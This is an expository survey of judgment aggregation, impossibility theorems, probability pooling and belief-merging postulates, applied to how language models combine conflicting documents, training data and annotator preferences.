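# Which Aggregation Rule Language Models Apply to Conflicting Sources

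## Conflicting sources and the rules that combine them

Judgment aggregation is the study of how a group can combine its members' yes-or-no judgments on connected questions into one set of judgments. It grew out of American legal scholarship of the 1980s and 1990s, and philosophers, economists and computer scientists have since developed it into a formal theory. Belief merging, a field in computer science, addresses much the same problem for databases, sensors and expert opinions. The problem also arises for large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their training text contains contradictions, as do the documents users give them, and the people who rate their answers disagree. The model still usually gives one reply, so it has combined the conflicting claims in some way without being given a rule for doing so.

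The standard example is a court case from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* presents. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Proposition p is that the contract put the defendant under an obligation, q is that the defendant breached it, and r is that the defendant is liable. By law, r is true exactly when p and q are both true.

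| | Obligation (p) | Breach (q) | Liable (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge's findings are consistent with the law, but the majority findings in the bottom row are not. Two of the three judges find an obligation, two find a breach, and two find no liability. Lawyers call this the doctrinal paradox. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gave the first proof that the problem extends well beyond majority voting.

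### The basic terms

A *source* is anything that provides a claim that may affect the decision. The sources here are judges, but they can also be documents, tools or dataset entries. The *profile* is the full list of each source's claims on each question, so the three judges' rows make up one profile. The *agenda* is the set of propositions the court wants to judge, together with their negations: p, q, r, not-p, not-q and not-r. An *aggregation rule* is a function that takes any profile and returns one collective result.

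*Proposition-wise majority* accepts each proposition exactly when more than half of the sources accept it, and it produces the bottom row of the table. The accepted propositions are *consistent* if they can all be true together, given the known constraints. An *integrity constraint* is a condition that the result must satisfy regardless of which propositions the sources accept. In the contract case, the law is the integrity constraint, and it leaves a judge only four consistent positions: yes to all three questions, yes to p alone, yes to q alone, or no to all three.

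Courts have two familiar ways to resolve this conflict. In a premise-based procedure, the judges vote only on p and q and apply the law to those results to decide r, so the defendant is liable. In a conclusion-based procedure, they vote only on r, and the defendant is not liable.

The premise-based procedure gives up *independence*, the property that the result on a proposition depends only on what the sources say about that proposition. To see this, suppose Judge 2 changes from "obligation but no breach" to "neither". The votes on liability stay as they were, one yes and two noes, but the majority for an obligation has gone, and the premise-based verdict flips from liable to not liable. (*Statistical independence* is something else: it means that the sources' errors are unrelated, which is a fact about the sources and not about the rule.)

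*Anonymity* holds when the result stays the same after sources swap positions. Majority voting has this property, but a court that always followed the judge in the first chair would not, because swapping seats could change the verdict. *Unanimity* requires a rule to accept whatever every source accepts. The three judges agree only on the law, so their case hardly tests unanimity, but List and Pettit have a workplace example that does. Three employees will forgo a pay rise to buy a safety device only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss is bearable. Each employee doubts a different condition, so all three vote against the sacrifice. But each condition has a two-to-one majority, so a premise-based procedure imposes the sacrifice anyway.

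Judgments in this theory are all or nothing, but sources often supply numbers, and averaging numbers can also produce inconsistent results. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) imagine three experts who estimate output per worker, the number of workers, and GDP, which is the product of the two. Each expert's figures multiply correctly, but the average output per worker (103,000 euros) times the average number of workers (30 million) gives a GDP of 3,090 billion euros, while the average of the GDP estimates is about 3,016 billion.

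*Linear pooling* takes a weighted arithmetic average of the sources' probabilities, while *geometric pooling* takes their weighted product and rescales it to sum to one. If two equally weighted forecasters put the chance of rain at 90 and 50 percent, linear pooling gives 70 percent and geometric pooling gives 75 percent. Belief merging adds rules that select the permitted outcome closest to the sources' claims.

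### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each token in turn. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that in pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters to make the text in a very large collection as probable as possible. This procedure does not label passages as true or false.

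Software generates an answer by drawing one token after another from these probabilities. A setting called the sampling temperature, T, first sharpens or flattens them by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. Suppose a model gives "liable" 60 percent and "not liable" 40. It answers "liable" in 60 percent of runs at temperature 1, in about 69 percent at temperature 0.5, and almost always at temperatures close to zero. The same model can therefore appear to choose answers in proportion to their support or to always take the leading answer, depending only on the temperature.

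After pretraining, developers first train the model on example answers written by people. In the next stage, preference fine-tuning, annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r. In the usual formula, the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). As Liu and colleagues note, only differences in score matter, so adding the same amount to every score changes no prediction. Developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. In the standard form, each answer gets one score, no matter how many annotators judged it.

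Many assistants also search a document collection or the web before they reply. The system places the retrieved passages in the prompt, so the model's next-token probabilities depend on them, but its parameters do not change.

### Where the conflicts lie

Most of the literature uses a classification that Xu and colleagues proposed in 2024 and that *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) summarises. It distinguishes conflicts within the model's memory (what its parameters retain from training), conflicts between that memory and the prompt, and conflicts among the passages in the prompt.

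Conflict within memory shows up as different answers to similar questions, and *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) traces it mainly to contradictions in the training data. Such contradictions are common even in well-maintained text. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) drew 700 facts at random from English Wikipedia, used an AI system to flag 44 that might contradict another Wikipedia fact, and confirmed 23 by hand. That is about 3.3 percent of the sample, and the true rate may be higher because the system can miss cases. In one of their examples, François de Bourbon-Montpensier received the duchy of Châtellerault in 1515, but a Wikipedia table dates the title to 1492, the year of his birth. A model that trains on both passages gets two dates and no indication of which is correct.

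A model's memory most often conflicts with its prompt because the facts have changed since training. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) identifies updated information as a prevalent cause. For example, the model's parameters may hold the name of last year's office-holder while the retrieved page has the new one.

Passages in the prompt can disagree in more ways than the court case suggests. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) lists six types: misinformation, inference, time, granularity, perspective and ambiguity. Voting makes sense for only some of these. If four old pages name one chief executive and a recent page names another, all five may be right for their dates, but a majority vote gives the wrong answer about today. If two pages describe different people with the same name, there is nothing to aggregate. AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps,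 can also face conflicts between their stored memory and their stored instructions for doing a job. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) studies these conflicts when neither source has authority over the other.

The classification leaves out conflict among the people whose preferences shape the model, though preference fine-tuning takes a position on it. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), it assumes that each person has a preference, that the rating task captures it, and that aggregation recovers the true signal where raters disagree. The last assumption suits noisy measurements of one quantity much better than it suits moral and political disagreement. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research in which annotators' disagreement reflects ambiguity or value pluralism, meaning here that several conflicting values are reasonable and none should simply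 override the rest. It also cites PRISM, a dataset of ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries, as evidence that preferences about AI answers are subjective and depend on context.

### What it means to apply a rule without having one

Formally, an aggregation rule is just a function from inputs to an output, and Dietrich and List stress that this definition also covers mechanisms nobody wrote down. Their example is a group of animals settling on a direction of travel, and they also mention merging databases and AI agents' inputs. A language model may therefore follow an aggregation rule that nobody coded into it. This claim can be tested, because a function must return the same output whenever the profile is the same. If rewording changes a model's answer while every source's position stays fixed, the answer is not a function of the profile alone. It may still be a function of a wider input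 that includes wording or order. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* found models that favour earlier evidence, which may be a definite rule but is not anonymous.

What behaviour can reveal is an *as-if rule*: a rule whose outputs match the model's answers, with no claim that the model represents the rule internally. Even this much is hard to pin down. Suppose a model reads the three judges' opinions and replies that the defendant is liable. That fits the premise-based procedure. It also fits following the first judge, finding liability whenever any judge does, and ignoring the judges in favour of a hunch from training that defendants in such cases lose. Three more prompts would separate these explanations:

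- Put Judge 2 first. A model that follows the first opinion now answers "not liable".
- Replace Judges 2 and 3 with judges who reject everything. The premise-based verdict becomes "not liable", while a model that needs only one judge's support still answers "liable".
- Remove the opinions altogether, and the hunch shows by itself.

Most test cases chosen at random would not distinguish the premise-based procedure from the conclusion-based one. List (2002), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, calculated how often the paradox arises if judges are statistically independent and equally likely to hold any of the four consistent positions. With three judges, it arises in 6 of the 64 possible profiles (9.38 percent), all reorderings of the one in the table. In the other 58, the two procedures agree about liability. The proportion depends heavily on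 the assumptions. With eleven judges it rises to about 22 percent, and to about 62 percent if nearly every judge accepts at least one premise.

Other rules are just as hard to tell apart. *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules and their properties* (Lang, Pigozzi and colleagues, 2015) compares a range of rules and shows that seven of them return the majority's judgments whenever those judgments are consistent, so no number of cases with consistent majorities could distinguish the seven. A rule that minimises the distance between the result and the source farthest from it is easier to identify, because it can depart from a consistent majority. If three of five judges reject everything, one accepts only the obligation and one accepts everything, the majority consistently rejects everything, but this rule picks a compromise that accepts exactly one of the two premises.

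Voting rules also usually agree on real-world data. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (Boehmer and Schaar, 2022) compared five voting rules on a large collection of rankings, many of them from sport and music charts. Each pair of rules chose the same winner in 74 to 96 percent of cases. Agreement was lowest between plurality, which counts only first places, and the Borda count, which scores an option by how often it beats the others across all comparisons. The rules agreed mainly because 86 percent of the elections had a Condorcet winner, an option that a majority prefers to each other option in head-to-head comparisons. Without one, agreement fell by 27 to 48 percentage points for all but one pair of rules. A report that a model "behaves like majority voting" therefore means little without knowing whether the test included cases where majority voting and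 other rules choose different winners.

A match may also fail to carry over to new conditions. When Sun and colleagues held the facts constant and changed only the task, the balance between memory and prompt shifted. Evidence from inside models is just as unsettled. Researchers had identified some attention heads, components that pass information between positions in the text, as favouring either memory or the prompt. According to *Memory vs. Context* (2026), Li and colleagues then found that such heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly. An as-if rule summarises behaviour over a range of cases, so the range should be stated with the rule.

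### What each kind of evidence can establish

A theorem covers every profile. If no function can have a certain set of properties, then no language model has them all, whatever its size or training. But an impossibility theorem does not show which property a particular model lacks. Theorems about training objectives describe the best solution under stated assumptions, often unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit it, and a real training run may produce a different solution.

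Training experiments come closest to a controlled test. The researchers write the contradictory documents themselves, so they know which documents support each side. To isolate a cause, they can double the support for one side and see how the answers change. But these experiments usually use a small model and artificial text, so the result may not transfer to a model trained on much of the web.

Prompt experiments can use the models that people actually rely on, and they allow the same control over the documents in view. However, the model's memory acts as an additional source whose claim is unlisted and whose weight is unknown. Counting sources is also difficult, because ten websites that carry the same agency report are hardly ten independent sources.

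An audit compares a model's answers or scores with a record of how people disagreed. It can show whose views the output resembles and whose are missing, but it cannot easily show why, because a bias toward some views could have come from pretraining, example answers or preference fine-tuning.

Observations of deployed assistants have the advantage of covering real use, and they can establish that a behaviour occurs and sometimes how often. But they rarely identify the aggregation rule behind it, because an outsider seldom knows which documents the system retrieved, what the developer's hidden instructions required, or which version of the model replied.

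## Impossibility theorems for combining judgments

The theorem with which List and Pettit extended the contract case's contradiction beyond majority voting applies to any agenda that contains two logically unrelated propositions, their conjunction and the negations of all three. It rests on anonymity and three further conditions:

- *Universal domain*: the rule returns a result for every profile in which each source's judgments are consistent and complete. Complete judgments accept either the proposition or its negation for everything on the agenda.
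- *Collective rationality*: the result is itself consistent and complete.
- *Systematicity*: the rule satisfies independence and also applies the same standard of support to every proposition. The second half of this condition is called neutrality.

No aggregation rule for two or more sources meets all four.

The proof for three sources starts from anonymity and systematicity, which together mean that acceptance can depend only on how many sources support a proposition. In the three-judge profile, p, q and not-r have two supporters each, while not-p, not-q and r have one each. If two supporters are enough, the rule accepts p, q and not-r, which contradicts the law. If two are not enough, the rule accepts none of them, so completeness requires it to accept not-p, not-q and r, and the law does not allow liability without an obligation.

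For larger odd numbers, List and Pettit add judges in pairs, one who says yes to all three questions and one who says no to all three. Each pair adds one supporter to every proposition and one to every negation, so p, q and not-r still have equal support and the same argument applies. For an even number, they build a profile that splits the judges equally on r, so the rule must accept both r and not-r or neither. The proof doesn't assume majority voting, so it also covers rules that require two-thirds or unanimity, and even rules that side with the minority.

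For some linked questions, however, proposition-wise majority always gives a consistent result. Grandi (2018), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, shows that this holds exactly when the integrity constraint is equivalent to a list of conditions that each link at most two propositions, such as "if A then B" or "not both A and B". Any two majorities share at least one source, so the majority result can break such a condition only if some source breaks it too. The contract case includes a condition on three propositions (not-p, or not-q, or r), and three majorities need not have a source in common. When questions have only pairwise links, inconsistent answers therefore cannot reveal that a model follows the majority on each one.

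### Dictatorship on rich agendas

Systematicity is a strong demand, because a court may reasonably require more support for some findings than for others. *Consistent Judgement Aggregation* (Nehring and Puppe, 2007) describes a rule for the contract case that drops only neutrality. The court accepts p, q or r only if every judge accepts it, and otherwise accepts its negation. This rule is always consistent, because all the judges accept r exactly when all of them accept p and all of them accept q. It is also anonymous and independent. But a single dissenter can block any positive finding, so the court in the example finds no obligation and no breach, even though two of the three judges accept that there was an obligation and two accept that there was a breach.

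On more complex agendas, even this option disappears. Dietrich and List (2005), in *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, drop anonymity and neutrality and assume only universal domain, collective rationality, independence and unanimity. They prove that only dictatorships meet these four conditions on a rich agenda. A dictatorship is a rule that always returns one fixed source's judgments, whatever the other sources claim.

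An agenda is rich in their sense if it meets two requirements. First, it must contain a *minimally inconsistent* set, meaning an inconsistent set that becomes consistent if any one member is removed. Negating some even number of that set's members must also make it consistent. The contract case meets this requirement because p, q and not-r are minimally inconsistent, and negating p and q gives "no obligation, no breach, not liable", which is consistent. Second, the agenda must be *path-connected*, meaning that a chain of entailments leads from any proposition to any other. Each entailment may use other propositions from the agenda as assumptions, provided these are compatible with the proposition it starts from and with the negation of the one it leads to.

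The contract case fails the second test. "Obligation" and "not liable" together entail "no breach", so some chains run from a yes to a no. But no chain runs from a no to a yes, and Nehring and Puppe's rule relies on this asymmetry by treating yes and no differently. Their rule is a counterexample to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's listing of the court agenda among the rich ones. Dietrich and List note that a three-proposition example with the same structure is not path-connected.

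A small change in the law removes the non-dictatorial options. Suppose liability requires a valid contract and a breach of either of two clauses. For this agenda, Nehring and Puppe's theorem allows only dictatorships, given the mild extra condition that additional support for a proposition never turns acceptance into rejection.

The three-judge table shows how one source can come to decide the outcome. A group of sources is decisive for a proposition if the rule accepts the proposition when exactly that group supports it. On a path-connected agenda, the same groups are decisive for every proposition. If Judges 1 and 2 form a decisive group, and Judges 1 and 3 form another, the rule accepts p, which the first pair supports, and q, which the second pair supports. It must then accept r, which only Judge 1 supports, so Judge 1 is decisive alone. List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*,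 applies this step to any two decisive groups on a rich agenda, so the sources they share also form a decisive group. Repeating the step narrows the decisive groups to one source.

Rankings are the best-known rich agenda. Condorcet observed in 1785 that if one voter ranks three options x, y, z, another y, z, x and a third z, x, y, then majorities prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x. Dietrich and List treat each comparison ("x is better than y") as a proposition and the requirement that rankings contain no cycles as the constraint. For strict rankings, the negation of "x is better than y" is "y is better than x", so accepting and rejecting are symmetric, and chains of entailment lead from any comparison to any other. Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem then follows as a special case. With three or more options, only a dictatorship turns every profile of rankings into a collective ranking, respects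 unanimous preferences, and decides each pair from the voters' preferences on that pair alone.

Gil Kalai showed in 2002 that if a neutral rule for combining rankings decides each pair separately and rarely contradicts itself by producing a cycle, it must be close to a dictatorship. *Classification aggregation* (2026) summarises this result and extends it to a different kind of problem. But "rarely" here means rarely when voters pick their rankings at random. Real rankings are much more orderly, as the high share of elections with a Condorcet winner indicates. A model could therefore follow majorities, be consistent on nearly all the questions people ask it, and still be far from a dictatorship.

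The problem also arises when the judgments are quantities rather than yes-or-no answers. Dietrich and List (2026) prove an impossibility theorem for judgments with many possible values, such as dates, prices and grades. It applies whenever three or more quantities constrain one another in a way that does not reduce to constraints on pairs. Taking the median of each quantity meets all the theorem's conditions except consistency. In their GDP example, the median output per worker and the median number of workers imply a GDP of 2,756 billion euros, but the median GDP estimate is 2,900 billion.

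### Ways out and their costs

Every workable rule gives up at least one condition. The three judges' profile shows how much depends on which one:

| Rule | Obligation (p) | Breach (q) | Liable (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise-based | yes | yes | yes |
| Conclusion-based | no result | no result | no |
| Fixed order: r, then p, then q | yes | no | no |
| Fixed order: r, then q, then p | no | yes | no |
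| More than two-thirds support | no result | no result | no result |
| Unanimity for yes, otherwise no | no | no | no |

The premise-based procedure, which gives up independence, works well when one set of questions clearly comes first, those questions are logically unrelated, and their answers settle everything else. List and Pettit warn that people often disagree about which propositions are the premises, since one person's premise may be another's conclusion. In a system of interdependent quantities such as the climate or the economy, there may be no natural starting point, and the result depends on which propositions are chosen as premises.

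Premise-based voting can also be manipulated. Judge 3 believes there was a breach but no obligation, and therefore opposes liability. By falsely voting "no breach", Judge 3 can change the premise-based verdict to "not liable". List reports that a rule is immune to this kind of misreporting only if it satisfies independence and never counts extra support against a proposition. Every rule that gives up independence, including the distance-based rules of belief merging, therefore gives someone an opportunity to gain by lying. This is a practical risk with web documents, since an author who wants a particular conclusion can misstate a premise.

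The conclusion-based procedure avoids contradiction by leaving the premises undecided. This is acceptable if the court only has to decide whether the defendant must pay. It is a poor choice for an assistant that must also explain its answer, because the majority's views on p and q support the opposite verdict.

A rule with a fixed priority order takes the propositions one at a time and follows the majority on each unless its earlier results already settle it. The order p, q, r gives the same verdict as the premise-based procedure, while starting with r keeps the majority verdict against liability but overrides the majority on whichever premise comes last. Whoever sets the order can therefore influence the outcome. List adds that this path dependence can also be an advantage, for instance when constitutional principles should come before ordinary law. An assistant that answers linked questions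 in sequence and keeps each new answer consistent with its earlier ones would behave like such a rule, with the user setting the order.

Supermajority rules give up completeness, so they can leave questions undecided. A threshold above (k − 1)/k guarantees consistency, where k is the size of the largest minimally inconsistent set on the agenda. In the contract case, k is 3. If p, q and not-r each had more than two-thirds support, fewer than a third of the sources would reject each one, so at least one source would accept all three, which no consistent source can do. With three judges, "more than two-thirds" means all of them, and since they don't all agree on any of the three questions, the rule leaves all three undecided.

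The accepted propositions can also have consequences that the rule does not accept. Suppose seven of ten sources accept that there was an obligation and seven accept that it was breached, but only four accept both. The rule then accepts the obligation and the breach but gives no verdict on liability, which follows from them. If the rule must accept whatever follows from the propositions it accepts, then independence and unanimity on a rich agenda lead to what List calls an oligarchy. This is a milder form of dictatorship, in which the rule accepts exactly what every member of some fixed group accepts.

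The remaining option is to restrict the profiles that the rule has to handle. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, proved that majority voting is consistent if the sources are *unidimensionally aligned*. This means that they can be ordered from left to right so that, for each proposition, all its supporters are on one side of all its opponents. With an odd number of sources, the majority judgments are then those of the middle source, which are consistent by assumption. The three judges cannot be ordered this way. Judge 1 would have to be in the middle, next to Judge 2 on obligation and Judge 3 on breach, but also at one end, because only Judge 1 accepts liability. Alignment is plausible where disagreement follows a single political spectrum, but much less plausible for factual errors, which can affect any claim in any document.

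Good sources can also make contradictions rare without such alignment. Dietrich and List's 2026 paper shows that if the sources' errors are statistically independent and each source is more likely than not to be right on every question, the majority result becomes more likely to be true as the number of sources grows. Since the truth is consistent, the probability of a contradiction falls towards zero. Earlier work by List found that this probability rises with the number of judges when they are equally likely to hold any consistent position, so the quality of the sources matters more than their number. Dietrich and List call their assumptions very unrealistic. Shared evidence can mislead all the sources at once, and then adding more does not bring the error rate down to zero.

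### Pooling probabilities

Combining probabilities is a more promising way to avoid the impossibility results. If each judge is certain of their findings, linear pooling with equal weights gives p and q each a probability of 2/3 and r a probability of 1/3. These probabilities are coherent because they result from assigning 1/3 to each judge's overall position and zero to the fourth permitted position. In general, a weighted average of coherent probability distributions is also coherent.

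Linear pooling also satisfies independence, because it averages each event's probabilities separately. János Aczél and Carl Wagner in 1980, and Kevin McConway in 1981, proved that linear pooling is essentially the only rule that does. For the core of the argument, suppose the same function f produces the pooled probability of every event. Take three mutually exclusive events that cover all possibilities, and let x, y and z be the lists of probabilities that the sources give to the first, second and third event.

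1. The pooled probabilities must sum to one, so f(x) + f(y) + f(z) = 1.
2. Merge the first two events into one. The sources give it x + y, so f(x + y) + f(z) = 1.
3. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y).

A function with this property and with values between 0 and 1 must be a weighted sum of the sources' probabilities. The weights must add up to one because an event that has probability one in every source must also have probability one in the combined judgment. The weights can be equal, so the rule can also satisfy anonymity. Independence therefore leads to averaging for probabilities, rather than towards dictatorship as it does for yes-or-no judgments.

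If f may differ from event to event, the rule can also mix in a fixed distribution, as if there were one more source. To exclude this, the theorem needs the extra condition that an event keeps probability zero if every source assigns it probability zero. The theorem also requires at least three mutually exclusive possibilities. With only two, such as rain and no rain, geometric pooling also satisfies independence, so this property cannot distinguish it from linear pooling in experiments with a single yes-or-no question.

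A weakness of linear pooling is that its result depends on whether forecasters update on new evidence before or after their forecasts are averaged. Suppose the two forecasters who put the chance of rain at 90 and 50 percent both learn something that is three times as likely if it will rain as if it will not. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of rain by three. If each forecaster updates first, they reach 96.4 and 75 percent, which average to 85.7 percent. If they average first, they start from 70 percent and reach 87.5 percent. The two results match only if the weights also shift towards the forecaster who gave the new evidence the higher probability, here from 50–50 to about 58–42. Geometric pooling gives 90 percent in either order without changing the weights.

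Linear pooling can also make events dependent when every source considers them independent. Suppose two experts agree that obligation and breach are statistically independent, but one gives each event a 90 percent chance and the other gives each 10 percent. The linear pool gives each event a 50 percent chance and both together 41 percent. If the events were independent, the joint probability would be 25 percent, which is what geometric pooling gives.

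Geometric pooling has the opposite weakness, because it violates independence. Suppose two sources both give option A a probability of 50 percent, but one splits the rest 40–10 between B and C and the other splits it 10–40. After rescaling, their disagreement about B and C raises A to about 56 percent. An option also gets zero pooled probability if any source gives it zero. If three judges are each certain of a different position, every position gets zero and the geometric pool is undefined.

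Under either method, the contradiction can return when someone converts the probabilities into verdicts. If they accept every proposition with a probability above one half, the linear pool of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3 becomes "obligation, breach, not liable". Proposition-wise majority is the same as equal-weight linear pooling with a threshold of one half when every source is fully certain. Geometric pooling gives the same verdicts if the judges are slightly less certain. If each judge gives 97 percent to their own position and 1 percent to each of the other three, p and q come out at about 62 percent and r at about 31 percent.

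Raising the threshold has the same effect as requiring a supermajority. A threshold above two-thirds restores consistency in the contract case but leaves all three questions unanswered. Philosophers know this problem as the lottery paradox. In a fair lottery with a thousand tickets and one winner, each ticket is almost certain to lose, but it is false that they all will. The GDP example is similar. In the pooled distribution, expected GDP need not equal expected output per worker times the expected number of workers. The three averages are therefore compatible as expectations and conflict only if someone reports them as definite figures.

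### How far the theorems bind a language model

The theorems assume that each source has a consistent view on every question, but a document in a prompt may address only one. The theorems can still apply to language models, because a user can paste in documents that cover every question, such as three complete judicial opinions. List and Pettit note that their result still holds if the rule must accept a wider range of inputs, because the original profiles remain among them.

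Incomplete documents make contradictions easier to produce. Suppose one document states only that there was an obligation, another only that there was a breach, and a third only that the defendant is not liable. Each document is consistent and no two disagree about any proposition, but a model that accepts every unopposed claim contradicts the law, under which an obligation and a breach together make the defendant liable.

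Anonymity is a fairness condition for people and need not apply to documents. A court's published ruling should count for more than a forum post. But unequal weights do not rule out contradictions. Suppose an official page counts double and three other pages count once each, so a proposition needs more than 2.5 of the 5 points to be accepted. The official page accepts the obligation but not the breach, two ordinary pages accept the breach but not the obligation, and the last page accepts both. Obligation and breach get three points each and liability gets one, so the vote accepts both conditions for liability but rejects liability, which again contradicts the law. On a rich agenda, weighted voting is certain to avoid such contradictions only if one source has more than half of the total weight, which makes that source a dictator.

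Following a different specialist on each question can also produce inconsistent judgments if liability has its own specialist, who may disagree with the other two. A model with a crude position bias, which always adopted the first document's judgments, would satisfy every condition in Dietrich and List's dictatorship theorem. It would meet the requirements of consistency, independence and unanimity while ignoring the other documents.

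Independence is the condition that a language model can most easily give up. When all the documents are in the prompt, the model can use their claims about obligation and breach to answer a question about liability, as the premise-based procedure does. No theorem then rules out consistent answers, though none guarantees them. But suppose an assistant runs a separate search for each question, and a search about the obligation returns only passages about the obligation. Its answer can then depend only on those passages and the model's own memory. This imposes something close to independence, so the assistant must give up another condition or risk contradictions between its answers.

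The last difference is that a model's outputs can express degrees of confidence. If its probabilities matched the linear pool, it could report without contradiction that there was probably an obligation, probably a breach and probably no liability. This hedged answer preserves information that three yes-or-no verdicts would lose. But if a user asks for a yes or no to each question, a model sampled at a temperature near zero picks the more probable answer, as a threshold at one half would, and gives the contradictory answers yes, yes and no every time.

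At temperature 1, with the three questions asked in separate conversations, the answers would conflict with the law in an average of 13 out of 27 cases, or about 48 percent. If the model instead answered all three questions in a single reply, with a one-third probability of giving each judge's position, every reply would be consistent. Each reply would also be the opinion of a single judge picked at random.

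## Merging by minimal distance

Most of the rules so far decide one proposition at a time and then have to deal with any contradictions between the results. Belief merging instead considers whole outcomes, discards those that the integrity constraint forbids, and selects whichever of the rest are closest to the sources' claims. Konieczny and Pino Pérez restate their now-standard 2002 framework in *Logic Based Merging* (2011).

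Each source provides a *belief base*, a finite set of statements that leaves some outcomes open and excludes the rest. The triple (1,0,0) denotes the outcome in which p is true and q and r are false. A judge with a complete opinion leaves one outcome open, while a document that asserts q and r without mentioning p leaves open (1,1,1) and (0,1,1). Merging can therefore use incomplete documents. It can also use a source whose claims violate the constraint. If two sources have the same base, that base counts twice.

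### The postulates

Konieczny and Pino Pérez require nine properties of a merging rule:

- IC0: the result satisfies the integrity constraint.
- IC1: if the constraint is consistent, so is the result.
- IC2: if the constraint and all the bases can be true together, the result is exactly their conjunction.
- IC3: logically equivalent bases and constraints give logically equivalent results.
- IC4: if two sources each satisfy the constraint, the result of merging them is compatible with both or with neither.
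- IC5: if two groups, merged separately, both select an outcome, then merging them together also selects it.
- IC6: if two groups, merged separately, have selected outcomes in common, then merging them together selects only those.
- IC7: if the constraint becomes stricter, any selected outcome that still satisfies it stays selected.
- IC8: if at least one selected outcome survives the stricter constraint, no new outcome joins the selection.

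IC0 and IC1 together guarantee a consistent result that satisfies the constraint, provided the constraint is not itself contradictory. This holds even if every source violates the constraint, so if three judges all find an obligation, a breach and no liability, the merged result still satisfies it. Proposition-wise majority fails IC0 in the contract case.

IC3, the irrelevance of syntax, excludes some older methods that pool all the statements and look for maximal consistent subsets, which are consistent sets that any further statement would make contradictory. Following an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suppose one document lists "there was an obligation" and "there was a breach" as separate statements, and another contains the statement "there was no breach". Both maximal subsets contain the obligation, so the method accepts it. If the first document joins its two claims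 into a single sentence, the method has to keep or drop both together, and the obligation is no longer certain.

IC3 also makes the order of the sources irrelevant, because reordering a profile produces an equivalent one. Haret, Pfandler and Woltran (2016) derive this property, called anonymity, in *Beyond IC Postulates*. The sensitivity to wording or order in the prompt experiments discussed later therefore violates IC3.

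IC4 is a fairness condition for two sources. If one judge holds (1,1,1) and another (0,0,0), the result may leave both positions open or exclude both, but not side with one judge. Mata Díaz and Pino Pérez (2016), in *Impossibility in Belief Merging*, drop this postulate because it forbids some sensible compromises. In their example, Anne ranks four routes, while Bob wants the one she ranks fourth and is indifferent among the others. Anne's favourite seems a fair choice, but IC4 forbids it because it sides with Anne over Bob. They add that the only known rules that satisfy IC4 are those defined by distances.

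Two optional postulates separate majority operators from arbitration operators. The majority postulate requires that any group's view prevails if enough copies of the group join the profile. The arbitration postulate favours median outcomes. If one source prefers A to B, another prefers A to C, and the two together are indifferent between B and C, then together they must prefer A to both B and C.

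Konieczny and Pino Pérez also proved that every rule satisfying IC0 to IC8 ranks all conceivable outcomes by their closeness to the profile, then selects the closest of those that the constraint allows. The constraint does not affect the ranking.

### From distances to a result

The usual ranking starts with the *Hamming distance*, which is the number of propositions on which two outcomes differ. If a source leaves several outcomes open, the nearest one counts. There are three common ways to combine the distances from an outcome to all the sources:

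- The *sum* adds them.
- The *maximum* keeps only the largest.
- *GMax* sorts them from largest to smallest and compares the lists entry by entry. The outcome with the smaller first entry wins, the second entry breaks ties, and so on.

Suppose three experts answer three unrelated yes-or-no questions, so there is no constraint. Two answer yes to everything and one answers no to everything.

| Outcome | Distances to the experts | Sum | Maximum | Sorted for GMax |
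|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1) | 0, 0, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3, 0, 0 |
| Any with two yeses | 1, 1, 2 | 4 | 2 | 2, 1, 1 |
| Any with one yes | 2, 2, 1 | 5 | 2 | 2, 2, 1 |
| (0,0,0) | 3, 3, 0 | 6 | 3 | 3, 3, 0 |

The sum selects (1,1,1), the majority's answer. The maximum selects all six mixed outcomes, because each is at most two steps from every expert. GMax narrows these down to the three with two yeses: (1,1,0), (1,0,1) and (0,1,1). No expert gave any of these answers. Even if a hundred experts answered (1,1,1), the maximum and GMax would select the same outcomes, because (1,1,1) would still be three steps from the lone dissenter.

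Such a compromise can be sensible when the sources express wishes. If two friends want to give both a book and a dinner and a third wants to give neither, giving only one of the gifts disappoints everyone equally. Compromise makes less sense when the sources report facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes two financial experts, one who expects four shares to rise and one who expects all four to fall. An arbitration operator yields the forecast that exactly two will rise. If the experts disagree about the whole market, both have good reason to reject that forecast.

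The three experts also agree that all three questions have the same answer, but the GMax result contradicts this. *Disjunctive Merging* (Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis, 2010) distinguishes two readings of unanimity. On the first, the result should include any outcome that the constraint allows and every source leaves open. On the second, any statement that follows from every source's base should also follow from the result. The IC postulates guarantee the first but not the second, which GMax violates here.

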